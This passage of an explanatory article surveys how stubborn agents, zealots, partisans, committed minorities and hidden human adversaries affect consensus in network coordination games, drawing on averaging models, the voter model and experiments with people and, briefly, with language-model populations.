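With two colours, a player cannot compromise. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, study a continuous coordination game in which each player i chooses an opinion xᵢ between 0 and 1 and tries to keep this cost low:

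cost = ½ × (sum over neighbours j of (xᵢ − xⱼ)²) + ½ × Kᵢ × (xᵢ − starting opinion of i)²

The first part penalises distance from the neighbours, and the second penalises distance from the player's own starting opinion. Kᵢ measures how much the player cares about the latter. The best response is a weighted average:

xᵢ = (sum of neighbours' opinions + Kᵢ × starting opinion of i) / (number of neighbours + Kᵢ)

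An ordinary player has K = 0 and takes the plain average of their neighbours. As K grows without limit, the player becomes a stubborn agent. A player with an intermediate K behaves as if they had an extra link of strength K to a stubborn copy of their starting self, much as a partisan player in the two-colour game behaves as if they had extra stubborn neighbours.

If all the stubborn agents hold the same opinion, everyone on a connected graph ends up sharing it, regardless of the stubborn agents' number or position. In the two triangles, a stubborn player 4 could not convert players 5 and 6 in the two-colour game, but would convert everyone under averaging. Cohesive groups cannot resist because even one dissenting neighbour shifts a player's average slightly, and these shifts accumulate.

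If the stubborn agents disagree, each free player settles on a weighted average of their opinions. Suppose a random walk starts at the player and moves each time to a neighbour chosen at random. The weight on a stubborn agent is the probability that the walk reaches that agent before any other stubborn agent. In equilibrium, each free player's opinion is the average of the neighbours' opinions. The probability of reaching a given agent first is also the average of the neighbours' probabilities, because the walk's first step is equally likely to lead to each neighbour.

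Ghaderi and Srikant also describe the equilibrium as an electrical circuit in which links are equal resistors, stubborn agents are voltage sources and each player's opinion is a voltage. This makes small cases easy to calculate. In a line of five players whose ends are stubborn at 0 and 1, the opinions are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. If the two ends are only partly stubborn, with K = 1, the opinions are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, so the ends themselves give way a little. In the two triangles, suppose that player 1 is stubborn at 0 and player 5 at 1:

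| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final opinion | 0 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 5/7 | 6/7 | 1 |

The largest gap is across the link between the triangles, where the two-colour game has its border.

This equilibrium is steady because all players keep averaging over all their neighbours. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010), players instead update through random encounters, and stubborn agents who disagree cause endless fluctuation and disagreement in opinions.

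A stubborn agent can slow averaging considerably. Without one, a complete graph nearly reaches agreement in about one round, since everyone sees nearly the same set of opinions. If one player in a complete graph of 20 is stubborn, the free players still agree with one another quickly. But the stubborn agent is only one of each free player's 19 neighbours, so each round removes just 1/19 of the remaining distance to that agent's opinion. The distance takes about 19 rounds to fall to roughly a third of its starting value. Five stubborn agents with the same opinion cut this to about four rounds. On a ring of 20 with one stubborn agent, it takes about 81 rounds because the influence has to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

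For general graphs, Ghaderi and Srikant prove an upper limit on this time when all the stubborn agents are fully stubborn:

time ≤ 2 × (longest distance to a stubborn agent) × (largest number of routes over one link) × (most neighbours of any free player)

The distance is the number of links from a free player to the nearest stubborn agent, and the routes are the shortest paths from each free player to a stubborn agent. Convergence can therefore be slow if some players are far from every stubborn agent or if many players depend on the same link. Adding stubborn agents speeds up convergence even if they disagree with one another, but the group then settles faster into disagreement. *Using First Hitting Times to Find Sets that Maximize the Convergence Rate* (2018) also treats placement as a random-walk problem and looks for the set of stubborn agents that a random walk reaches soonest on average.

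Ghaderi and Srikant suggest from their formula that players with many neighbours are good candidates for stubbornness, as a rule of thumb that still needs a rigorous test. This contradicts the simulations of majority rule, in which the best-connected players did badly, but the two results concern different questions. Under averaging, any stubborn agent eventually succeeds, and having many neighbours speeds this up. A stubborn agent under majority rule has to help push particular players past the one-half threshold, so links to players who never reach it are wasted.

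Choosing stubborn agents is also easier under averaging. Researchers have shown that several natural goals then have diminishing returns, so adding agents one at a time gives good results. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) addresses a closely related problem. It uses optimisation to place new stubborn agents where they shift a population's final opinions as far as possible when some members are already stubborn.

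### Copying one neighbour at random

In the voter model, a player who revises picks one neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's colour. This is not a best response, because a player with four blue neighbours and one red one switches to red a fifth of the time, although blue would earn more. Physicists who study the model usually call a stubborn agent a "zealot".

On any finite connected graph, a single zealot eventually converts everyone. Each player copied their colour from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. Traced backwards, this trail is a random walk that reaches the zealot after enough time, so every player ends up with the zealot's colour.

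Conversion can be slow. In the complete graph of 20 players, with one zealot on red and everyone else starting on blue, it takes about 575 revisions on average, or roughly 30 per free player. Under majority rule on the same graph, one stubborn red player never converts anyone, but ten convert all the others as soon as each has revised once.

Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, examined infinite grids, where the trail may never reach the zealot. Unlike a stubborn agent, Mobilia's zealot can be swayed by its neighbours, but it returns to its favoured opinion on its own at some rate. On a line or a flat grid, every player still eventually adopts that opinion, because a random walk in one or two dimensions is certain to reach any given point. This happens extremely slowly on the flat grid, where the remaining disagreement shrinks as 1 divided by the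 logarithm of time. In three dimensions, a random walk may never reach a given point, so the zealot has a lasting influence only on nearby players, and this influence is inversely proportional to distance.

The favoured colour also wins if everyone has a slight bias towards it. According to the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), if each revising player picks one particular colour with probability α and otherwise copies a neighbour, the group almost certainly settles within order n log n / α single revisions on any network. Majority rule has no such general limit, because a small bias in every player leaves the two triangles gridlocked.

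Whom players consult can change how long consensus takes without changing which opinion wins. *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024) considers players who consult direct neighbours while they hold one opinion and neighbours of neighbours while they hold the other. When players have few neighbours, the group tends towards the first opinion. A stubborn agent who holds that opinion shortens the time to consensus. A stubborn agent who holds the second opinion still wins over the group, but this takes far longer because the group tends the other way.

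With zealots on both sides, copying never stops. Ghaderi and Srikant report that Yildiz and colleagues had earlier studied this model and found that the probabilities of the colours settle into a stable pattern. The probability that a player is red then equals that player's final opinion under averaging. If player 1 of the two triangles is stubborn on blue and player 5 on red, player 4 keeps changing colour but is red 5/7 of the time in the long run.

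These probabilities do not measure how often the free players agree with one another. In a large complete graph with one zealot on each side, each free player is red half the time, yet every overall split between red and blue is about equally likely. With five zealots on each side, the red share stays closer to half, typically varying by about 15 percentage points either way. On a flat grid, the zealots' positions also matter. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) simulated two opposed zealots placed next to each other, and the group was most often close to full agreement on one colour or the other.

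## What happens when people are paid to want different outcomes?

In experiments with people, the closest equivalent to a stubborn agent is usually a partisan player. Under the unanimity payoff, this player has to weigh holding out for their preferred colour against the risk that nobody is paid.

### 81 votes among 36 students

Kearns and colleagues ran 81 games in one session of several hours with the same 36 students, all from a University of Pennsylvania course on network science. Each game lasted at most a minute, and the students could switch between red and blue as often as they liked. They saw their neighbours' colours, the links among those neighbours, and how many other neighbours each neighbour had. A progress bar showed the share of links whose two ends matched, but not which colour was ahead. Before each game the software moved everyone to a random position and scrambled the colours.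 One student's red might be another's blue, so the group could not simply agree on red every time.

Kearns and colleagues tested nine networks, each with about 101 links, under three payment schemes. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 81 games. In 54 games, half the players earned more for red and half for blue. In the other 27, the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected players preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other.

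| Payment scheme | Payments for the preferred and the other colour | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, opposed | $1.25 and $0.75 in both camps | 19 of 27 |
| Strong, opposed | $1.50 and $0.50 in both camps | 14 of 27 |
| Asymmetric | strong in one camp, weak in the other | 22 of 27 |

The group solved 55 of the 81 games, in an average of 43.9 seconds. In 18 of the 22 successful asymmetric games, it settled on the colour of the camp with the stronger preference.

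Kearns and colleagues conclude that "extremists" help in a fairly indifferent population, and that two opposed camps of extremists do the most harm. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks in the table. The asymmetric games did better than the two opposed schemes combined (22 of 27 against 33 of 54), and the researchers found this difference significant at the 5 per cent level. But gaps of three or five games between single schemes could easily be due to chance. The same 36 people also played every game, so the 81 results are not fully independent.

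A later experiment gives better evidence that strong opposed preferences hinder consensus. In *Behavioral Experiments on a Network Formation Game* (Kearns, Judd and Vorobeychik, 2012), groups of 36 played the same voting game while buying the links between them. In the first session, groups agreed in 7 of 12 games when both colours paid the same, but in only 4 of 24 when each player's preferred colour paid four times as much as the other. When it paid twice as much, groups did about as well as with equal pay.

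### Who sat where

Depending on the game, the typical player in the 54 games with equal camps had twice as many links inside their own camp as outside, equal numbers of each, or half as many inside as outside. Suppose everyone starts on their preferred colour and follows the majority rule. With mostly internal links, each camp is a cohesive group and play is stuck from the start. With mostly external links, most players see a majority for the other colour and want to switch at once.

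Consistent with this, the students solved 14 of 18 games with mostly external links, but 17 of 36 with internal or balanced ones. Kearns and colleagues suggest that players who could see the opposition tried their less profitable colour earlier, which mixed the colours faster. The 17 successes suggest that players didn't simply start on their preferred colours and follow the majority rule, since they would then often have stayed on those colours.

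The researchers built half of these networks by linking players at random. For the other half they used preferential attachment, in which each new player tends to link to players who already have many links, so a few players become hubs. The students solved 20 of 27 games on the networks with hubs and 11 of 27 on the random networks, although the camps and payments were the same.

Hubs had even more influence when they shared a preference. In the 27 games with a well-connected minority, the group agreed 24 times, always on the minority's colour, even when the minority had only six members. Players usually rushed to the majority's colour at first and then reversed. With a minority of six, most moves in the first 20 seconds were away from the colour that eventually won.

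A likely reason is that a player with few links may see mostly hubs, so a colour that few people hold can look like the local majority. Kearns, Judd and Vorobeychik later gave new subjects the same networks and preferences but let them buy extra links. Those groups agreed in 22 of 36 games, and about a third of the agreements were on the majority's colour. The researchers think the extra links helped members of the majority realise they were the majority, which made them less willing to give in.

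### Were stubborn players to blame for the failures?

The group failed in 26 of the 81 games, but people who held out alone against all their neighbours caused few of these failures. As time ran out in the failed games, there were only 30 cases of a player defying every neighbour. Players who had held out like this for more than the last two seconds caused 5 of the 26 failures. Three people were responsible for all five, and the one responsible for three of them still accepted the less profitable colour in 38 of the 55 successful games.

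These figures rule out only one kind of stubbornness, which is holding a colour against every neighbour. A player who keeps blue while seven of eight neighbours are red is not counted. Two such players who are linked to each other can hold out until the deadline without either appearing in the total. In the exit survey, 21 of the 36 students said they had noticed or suspected others of being irrationally stubborn. Three admitted to it themselves, because they did not want the small payments.

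Kearns, Judd and Vorobeychik tested more directly whether stubbornness explained failures to agree. Players in their first two sessions agreed in only 44 per cent of games, against 68 per cent in the original experiment. Players paid for links out of their earnings, so someone who had bought several might have only a few cents left to gain from the less profitable colour, and little reason to accept it. To test this, the researchers gave new subjects networks that earlier subjects had built, and did not let them buy links. They restored the original payments in some games and kept the reduced ones in others. Success rates stayed low either way, so the reduced payments were not the main problem. The researchers instead suspect that the problem was the networks, which depended on a few highly central players to connect everyone else.

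### Why holding out can pay

Suppose a player earns $1.50 for blue and $0.50 for red, and most of the group is red. To take some invented odds, say that if the player gives in, the group agrees on red 90 per cent of the time. If the player holds out, the group ends on blue 35 per cent of the time, ends on red 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. The player's expected earnings are

- giving in: 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45
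- holding out: 0.35 × $1.50 + 0.25 × $0.50 = $0.65

Holding out is the better choice for this player, even though it cuts the chance of consensus from 90 to 60 per cent. The expected earnings of someone with the opposite preference fall from $1.35 to $0.55, a loss far larger than the player's gain. If players on both sides reason this way, each takes a sensible risk, but the group often earns nothing.

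The size of the payments can change the decision. With the weaker payments of $1.25 and $0.75 and the same odds, holding out earns an average of about $0.63 and giving in about $0.68, so the player should give in. The results for the two opposed schemes differ in the direction this predicts, though this may not be the reason.

More stubborn students earned more in the experiment. Kearns and colleagues measured stubbornness as the time a student kept the preferred colour while it was in the local minority. Its correlation with average earnings was 0.43, or 0.55 when they counted only the first nine seconds of each game. Students who changed colour often in the opening seconds earned less (a correlation of −0.58). The researchers call the successful players "tastefully" stubborn because all of them gave way a good deal. The highest earner got the preferred colour in 28 of the 55 successful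 games and accepted the other colour in 27. Everyone else gave way more often, in one case 40 times.

The comparison doesn't show that stubbornness raised these students' earnings, for at least two reasons. One is that it leaves out the money lost through stubbornness. All 36 students played in all 81 games, so a failed game cost every student their payment, whoever caused it. Differences in total earnings can only come from who got the larger payment in the 55 games that succeeded. If one very stubborn student had caused ten games to fail, everyone would have earned less, but that student might still have earned more than the rest.

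The other problem is luck in the random placement. In the 27 games with a well-connected minority, a student could expect to be in the minority about seven times, but some would have been in it nine or ten times and others only five. When the group agreed, minority members earned between 50 cents and a dollar more than everyone else. They also tended to score as stubborn just for keeping their colour for a while, since most of their neighbours preferred the other one. A student who was often in the minority would therefore tend to have a high stubbornness score and high earnings, even if stubbornness had no effect on earnings.

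Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because stubbornness varied more between students than random placement could account for. Total earnings, however, ranged from $46.50 to $58.75, about the spread that random placement alone would produce, so any effect of personal style on earnings was probably modest. To measure that effect properly, an experimenter would have to decide who is stubborn, as in experiments with players whose behaviour is fixed by design.

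### One partisan or two in a group of seven

Everyone in the student experiment was partisan, so it cannot show the effect of going from no partisans to one. Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2022) studied this in *Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics*, with 342 groups of seven people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of up to 50 rounds, everyone chose blue or yellow after seeing their neighbours' previous choices. If the group agreed, each member received a bonus that began at 50 cents and fell by a cent a round.

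Some groups had no partisans. Others had one "leader", who earned an extra 50 cents if the group chose a particular colour, or two "opponents", who were offered the same bonus for opposite colours. Players did not know which kind of group they were in. The networks had either 8 or 14 links. Some were random, and others had a fixed design, with a dumbbell shape for 8 links and a lattice with clustered neighbours for 14.

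The main comparisons are hazard ratios, where a number above 1 means that the first kind of group reached consensus faster:

| Comparison | Hazard ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No partisans against two opponents | 1.95 | 1.35 to 2.83 |
| One leader against two opponents | 1.72 | 1.16 to 2.56 |
| One leader against no partisans | 0.88 | 0.61 to 1.27 |
| 14 links against 8, no partisans | 3.13 | 1.82 to 5.39 |
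| 14 links against 8, one leader | 4.45 | 2.25 to 8.81 |
| 14 links against 8, two opponents | 1.06 | 0.54 to 2.08 |

The last three rows cover only the random networks, which give the cleanest comparison of link numbers.

Among the groups that agreed under a single leader, 73 per cent chose the leader's colour. Gaisbauer and colleagues found no sign that leaders sped up agreement, though they had expected leaders to do so by giving the group something to organise around. When most of the group happened to start on the other colour, agreement came more slowly than in groups without partisans (hazard ratio 0.59), apparently because winning over an existing majority takes time.

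This result is compatible with the finding that extremists helped the students. The students did better in asymmetric games than in games between evenly matched camps, whereas Gaisbauer and colleagues compared one partisan with none. Both results are consistent with the idea that a clear imbalance of interest is easier to resolve than an even conflict, but no easier than having no conflict.

With two opponents, extra links no longer seemed to help, but the interval for that comparison is wide, ranging from half the speed to double. The result therefore does not refute the model in *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (Mazzoli and Sánchez, 2017), which predicts that more connections help people with conflicting preferences to coordinate. A test of whether the effect of links differed between the three kinds of group gave p =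 0.012 for random networks alone, but p = 0.069 when it also included the fixed designs.

The opponents' position may matter more than their number of links. Gaisbauer and colleagues found no advantage for the opponent with more neighbours, who won 42 per cent of the time. But Giese, Gaisbauer and colleagues (2023), in *The role of position in consensus dynamics of polarizable networks*, studied 228 new groups of seven, all on the dumbbell network, and found that the better-connected opponent won 68 per cent of the time. When the opponents had equally many neighbours, groups agreed at about 2.7 times the rate (hazard ratio) if the two could see each other. If they could not, each side of the dumbbell tended to settle on its own colour, much like the two linked triangles. The new groups also confirmed that a single leader usually wins, as they settled on the leader's colour in 35 of 41 agreements.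 Conflict slowed agreement less this time, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Both experiments lost many groups because the game ended for all seven players as soon as one left. In the first experiment, this happened to 19 per cent of groups with a leader and 33 per cent of groups with opponents. Only 5 and 3 per cent, respectively, played all 50 rounds without agreeing. In the second, 72 of the 156 groups with opponents ended early. The survival analysis counts these groups as unfinished when they stopped, which is fair if people leave for reasons unrelated to how the game is going. If they leave because the group seems stuck, the method will probably underestimate how much conflict slows agreement. Gaisbauer and colleagues found no clear difference in drop-out rates between their experimental conditions (p = 0.10) and thought this kind of bias very unlikely,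 but a result that close to significance is only mildly reassuring.

Groups can reach consensus even when every member prefers a particular outcome. In Gradwohl, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2023), *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree*, all six members of each group had a preferred colour, and each had only two links at a time. Of 244 groups, 69 per cent reached consensus, 26 per cent lost a member and 5 per cent ran out of rounds. Groups with a majority preference for one colour were no faster than evenly divided ones. In groups that could choose their own links, players tended to avoid people who already agreed with them. These groups reached consensus faster than groups with fixed links (hazard ratio 1.70).

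### What rules were the players following?

Gaisbauer and colleagues analysed 13,550 choices by indifferent players and 2,599 by partisans. Indifferent players leaned towards the colour that most of their visible neighbours had chosen in the previous round, but they were also reluctant to switch colours. Partisans' odds of choosing the colour they didn't prefer were about one-fourteenth as high when all their neighbours were on their preferred colour as when none were. Those odds also rose by 12 per cent per round, which compounds to a threefold increase over ten rounds.

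The researchers then tested how well seven simple rules predicted each player's next choice. The best for indifferent players was majority-with-inertia, the majority rule with the usual convention that a tied player keeps their colour. It predicted about three in four choices correctly, compared with half for guessing. Copying a random neighbour did better than guessing but worse than the majority rules. None of the seven rules always repeated the player's last choice, as opposed to their first choice of the game. Such a rule would have been hard to beat, given how much inertia the players showed.

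The rule that best predicted partisans' choices was never to switch. The second best was to switch only when every visible neighbour had chosen the other colour. But when Gaisbauer and colleagues simulated whole groups with partisans who never switched, the groups never agreed unless the researchers added some randomness, whereas most of the real groups did agree. A rule can predict most of a partisan's choices and still miss the few that decide the game. The other rules for partisans all did about equally well, predicting the outcome for about 60 per cent of groups and missing the finishing time by roughly eight to ten rounds. The researchers infer that the indifferent players were mainly responsible for groups reaching consensus. Every group had five or six indifferent players, so this may not hold for groups made up mostly of partisans.

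For the students, who were all partisan, Kearns and colleagues tried a rule that weighs payments against neighbours' choices. The probability of choosing a colour is proportional to

(payment for that colour) × (share of neighbours holding it)

A player with two blue and three red neighbours might earn $1.50 for blue and $0.50 for red. The weights are then 1.50 × 0.4 = 0.6 for blue and 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.3 for red, so the player chooses blue two thirds of the time. If all five neighbours are red, the weight for blue is zero and the player chooses red. Simulated players who followed this rule on the same networks tended to be slow in the same games as the students, with a correlation of 0.60 between their times.

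A rule like this can be disastrously slow if the camps are in the wrong places. Kearns and Tan (2008), in *Biased Voting and the Democratic Primary Problem*, consider a line of players in which the left half prefers blue and the right half prefers red. They count each player as one of their own neighbours. Once everyone has their preferred colour, the only possible change is for the border between the colours to move. If blue starts to spread into the right half, the players next to the border all prefer red:

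- the nearest red player turns blue with probability 1/7
- the nearest blue player turns back to red with probability 3/5

With the strong payments of $1.50 and $0.50, the border is 4.2 times as likely to retreat towards the middle as to advance. Consensus requires it to advance all the way to one end, so the expected time grows roughly 4.2-fold each time a player is added to each half. With the weak payments the factor is about 2, so the growth is still exponential. Without preferences, the time needed for the same kind of copying grows no faster than about the cube of the group's size, times a logarithm. Kearns and Tan prove that the delay is exponential for a broad class of rules in which players favour their own colour by a fixed margin. Their remedy is a more elaborate procedure that lets players declare themselves undecided.

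People may avoid the worst of this delay because they give their preferences less weight as the game goes on. The partisans in the groups of seven became much more willing to compromise in later rounds, whereas the simple rule doesn't take into account how many rounds have passed.

### When each matching neighbour pays

Under the pairwise payoff, players can earn money without consensus, so partisans have less reason to give in. In *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination* (2013), a player with a bonus of b for blue earns the most by sticking with blue until red neighbours outnumber blue ones by more than b. The group earns more in total if the player switches once the margin exceeds b/2, because every mismatched link also costs the neighbour a point.

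Suppose a player gets a 3-point bonus for choosing blue and has four red neighbours and two blue ones. Blue earns the player 5 points and red earns 4, so the player stays on blue. If the player switched to red, they would lose one point, but their neighbours would gain two in total, leaving the group one point better off.

Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, tested people under this kind of payoff. They ran 12 sessions in Madrid and Utrecht, each with 20 participants, ten who preferred blue and ten who preferred yellow. Matching a neighbour earned a player 10 points on their preferred colour and 8 on the other, and a mismatch earned nothing. Participants played 20 rounds on each of three networks, which all had the same number of links.

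Preferences this mild rarely change the best response. If m of a player's k neighbours hold the player's preferred colour, that colour is better when 10m > 8(k − m), which simplifies to m > 4k/9. A player with up to eight neighbours should therefore follow the majority, and choose the preferred colour if the neighbours are evenly split. Only players with an even number of neighbours can face such a split, so Broere and colleagues expected those players to get their preferred colour more often.

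The network made a large difference to the result:

- On the network with a few hubs, every session settled on a single colour, usually with less than one dissenter on average over the last five rounds.
- On the network with tight clusters, every session settled down, but typically with both colours still in use. The average diversity was what a split of 15 to 5 would give.
- On the random network, six of the 12 sessions were still changing at the end, and the others had mostly settled on one colour.

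The clustered sessions resemble the gridlock of majority-rule players. People began with different preferences, each cluster settled on one colour, and the players inside it had no reason to change. In the students' game, players would have earned nothing from such a split, but here a player whose neighbours all matched earned the same whatever the rest of the network did. The difference in diversity between the clustered and random networks was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), partly because many of the random sessions had not finished.

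Broere and colleagues also compared their participants with a computer model from their earlier study, *Network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (2017). Its simulated players start with their preferred colour and then become more likely to choose whatever would have paid best in the previous round. In the last five rounds, the model predicted 96 per cent of choices on the network with hubs, 76 per cent on the clustered network and 59 per cent on the random one. With hubs, it predicted the winning colour in 10 of 12 sessions, and in the other two the group agreed on the opposite colour.

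Players with more neighbours chose their preferred colour more often, and so did players with an even number of neighbours. Both effects were clear in the combined data. In separate analyses of each network, the number of neighbours mattered only on the network with hubs, and having an even number mattered only on the clustered one. Broere and colleagues used only one network of each type, so some of these differences may come from the particular graphs they chose.

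## What happens when some players are committed to one choice or to preventing agreement?

Partisan players may hold out for a while and then switch. To study how truly stubborn agents affect a group of people, experimenters can plant players who are told never to switch. If the planted players all hold the same choice, researchers call them a committed minority. Experimenters can also include adversaries, who earn money only if the others fail to agree.

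### How large a minority can overturn a convention?

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly assigned each group's members to new pairs, showed both partners the same face, and asked each to type a name for it. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they differed, then saw what the partner had typed. Players earned nothing for wider agreement and did not know how large their group was. This is a pairwise payoff on a complete graph, except that players see one neighbour at a time.

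Once a group had settled on a name, the planted players all began to enter a different one, such as "Mary", and kept to it until the end. The other players could not tell who was planted. In five groups the committed minority made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and in the other five it made up 25 per cent or more:

- Below 25 per cent, the minority always failed. On average, only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent.
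- At 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players adopted the new name.
- At 31 per cent, all of them did.

In one pair of groups, a single extra planted player separated failure from success.

If size made no difference, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that the five largest minorities were also the five successful ones. But the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the tipping point. No group had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. The groups also played for about 45 rounds on average, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to be universal.

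### Why a quarter can be enough

When players on a complete graph see everyone's current choice, stubborn agents need to make up about half the group to overturn an established consensus. Players in the naming experiment had only their memories of what past partners chose. Centola and colleagues model them as choosing the most common name from their last M encounters, and estimate M at about 12.

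Suppose that 25 per cent of a large group is committed to the new name, and that ordinary players use whichever name was more common among their last 12 partners. On average, 3 of those partners used the new name, too few to make a player switch. But partners are drawn at random, so the new name outnumbers the old for about 1.4 per cent of ordinary players and ties with it for another 4 per cent. If players toss a coin at a tie, about 3.4 per cent of ordinary players will use the new name. Everyone then meets it slightly more than a quarter of the time, so a few more players switch, and the process repeats.

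Whether this growth stops depends on the equation

s = c + (1 − c) × f(s)

where c is the committed share, s is the share of the whole group using the new name, and f(s) is the probability that the new name wins in a memory of 12 encounters. With c at 20 per cent, growth stops when s is about 21.3 per cent. At that point, as many ordinary players drift back to the old name as try the new one. With c at 25 per cent, the equation has no solution short of everyone using the new name. The change is slow at first and then accelerates.

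The boundary between the two cases is 24.2 per cent, which is also what Centola and colleagues found by simulating groups of 1,000 or more. It depends strongly on memory. Longer memories make a misleading run of encounters rarer, so the minority has to be larger, reaching 40 per cent when M is 100. With a memory of only three encounters, the equation gives a boundary of one ninth.

The tipping point also depends on players' preferences. If ordinary players earn twice as much from matching on the new name as on the old one, a minority of less than 10 per cent can succeed. If they earn twice as much from the old name, the equation gives a tipping point of about 43 per cent. In simulated networks where players meet only a few neighbours, the tipping point drops slightly but stays above 20 per cent.

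The memory rule correctly predicted about 80 per cent of people's choices. This is weaker support than it sounds, because always predicting the established name would also have been right much of the time, at least in the groups that never tipped. The sizes at which groups tipped are more informative, because they fit a memory of roughly 9 to 13 encounters, close to the researchers' estimate from earlier experiments.

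Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a comparable game with large language models. Each group consisted of copies of one model, which chose between two names and could draw on their last five encounters (three for Llama 3). Groups starting afresh usually favoured one name. Overturning agreement on that name took a committed share of 12.5 per cent with Llama 3, 21 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42 per cent with Llama 3.1 and 67 per cent with Llama 2. Overturning agreement on the other name took 2 per cent with Llama 3, 21 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46 per cent with Llama 2, while the Llama 3.1 groups abandoned it without any committed players. The equation above gives about 17 per cent for a memory of five and 11 per cent for a memory of three, which is close to some of these results and far from others.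 Critics suggested that the models might be repeating what they had learned about such games in training. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers cited the groups' preferences for particular names and the tipping points as evidence that the models were doing more than that.

### Players paid to prevent agreement

*Robust coordination in adversarial social networks* (Hajaj, Joveski and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the experiments with adversaries. In the experiments, 556 people recruited through Mechanical Turk played 1,080 games of up to 60 seconds. Every game had 20 regular players, each of whom earned a 20-cent bonus if all 20 held the same colour at the same moment. Each game also had zero, two or five adversaries, who each earned 40 cents if that never happened. Players saw only their neighbours and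 did not know who the adversaries were, or whether there were any. Adversaries could not identify one another either.

The three kinds of network were sparse random networks averaging 2.6 neighbours per player, denser random networks averaging 5.1, and networks with hubs, also averaging 5.1. In half the conditions, players could send typed messages to their neighbours.

More adversaries meant fewer agreements, and all the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The paper's text states the success rate only for games without adversaries, but the average times allow a rough estimate of the others:

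| Adversaries | Average time (seconds) | Games reaching consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2 | 58 per cent |
| 2 | 46.0 | about 46 per cent (estimate) |
| 5 | 53.0 | about 23 per cent (estimate) |

The estimates assume that the averages count a failed game as 60 seconds, which seems likely because the median successful game took 22 seconds. They also assume that successful games took equally long in all three conditions. If adversaries slowed those games too, the true success rates were somewhat higher than estimated. The type of network mattered about as much as the adversaries did. Games averaged 40.4 seconds on networks with hubs, 45.0 on the denser random networks and 55.9 on the sparse ones.

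Adversaries can do harm just by standing between regular players. In 16 per cent of games with two adversaries and 34 per cent of games with five, removing the adversaries would have split the regular players into separate pieces. Groups in these games agreed only 14 to 15 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce a similar figure. If two pieces each have a 58 per cent chance of agreeing internally and then match half the time, the result is

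0.58 × 0.58 × ½ ≈ 17 per cent

The shortfall of two or three points could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 180 such games, but Hajaj and colleagues take it as a sign that the adversaries' behaviour did further damage.

Two other results are better evidence that behaviour mattered. If adversaries had done harm only by splitting the network, five of them would have reduced the success rate from 58 to about 44 per cent, but the estimated fall is much larger. Even regular players who were directly linked, whom no adversary could separate, ended on the same colour less often when there were more adversaries.

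### How the adversaries behaved

The adversaries did not act like stubborn agents. They changed colour 3.1 times per game when there were two of them and 3.5 times when there were five, compared with 2.4 and 2.9 times for regular players. To describe these choices, Hajaj and colleagues fitted equations to the games without messages. For players who had no neighbour publicly marked as trustworthy, the log-odds of switching in the next second were

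regular player: −3.98 + 2.65 × other − 0.33 × same

adversary: −2.80 − 1.13 × other + 1.19 × same

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. "Other" and "same" are the shares of neighbours on the other colour and on the player's own. If these shares enter the equations as fractions between 0 and 1, and a negligible term for the number of neighbours is left out, the probabilities are:

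| Neighbours on the other colour | Regular player switches | Adversary switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Half | 5.6 per cent | 5.9 per cent |
| All | 21 per cent | 1.9 per cent |

Regular players therefore followed their neighbours, though with a good deal of inertia, and adversaries did nearly the reverse.

Hajaj and colleagues describe the adversaries as surprisingly unaggressive. The table supports this only slightly, but the description fits the adversaries' first choice of colour well. When all their neighbours had picked the same colour, regular players joined them about 99 per cent of the time, whereas adversaries opposed them only about two-thirds of the time.

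The adversaries' messages also fit this. They sent 0.78 messages per game, compared with 1.11 for regular players. They were more likely than others to urge a colour that most of their neighbours did not hold, but only when the majority colour led by three neighbours or fewer.

The researchers suspect that adversaries held back to avoid detection, since neighbours might ignore a player who was obviously working against them. They also suggest that adversaries may have had limited skill or been reluctant to harm others. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because adversaries were always hidden. Comparing hidden adversaries with publicly identified ones would be a more direct test.

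Messages helped the regular players more than the adversaries. They raised the success rate by 23.5 per cent in relative terms with no adversaries, 35.1 per cent with two and 54.5 per cent with five. On networks with hubs, two adversaries reduced the success rate by over 30 per cent when players could not send messages, but had no significant effect when they could.

An earlier experiment by Vorobeychik, Joveski and Yu found that messages between neighbours helped little. Hajaj and colleagues attribute the difference to their removal of a progress bar that had shown players how close the group was to consensus. This is plausible, since messages are more useful when players have no other information about the wider group. But the two experiments used different people at different times, so comparing them is not a controlled test of the bar's effect.

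### Why trusted players helped so little

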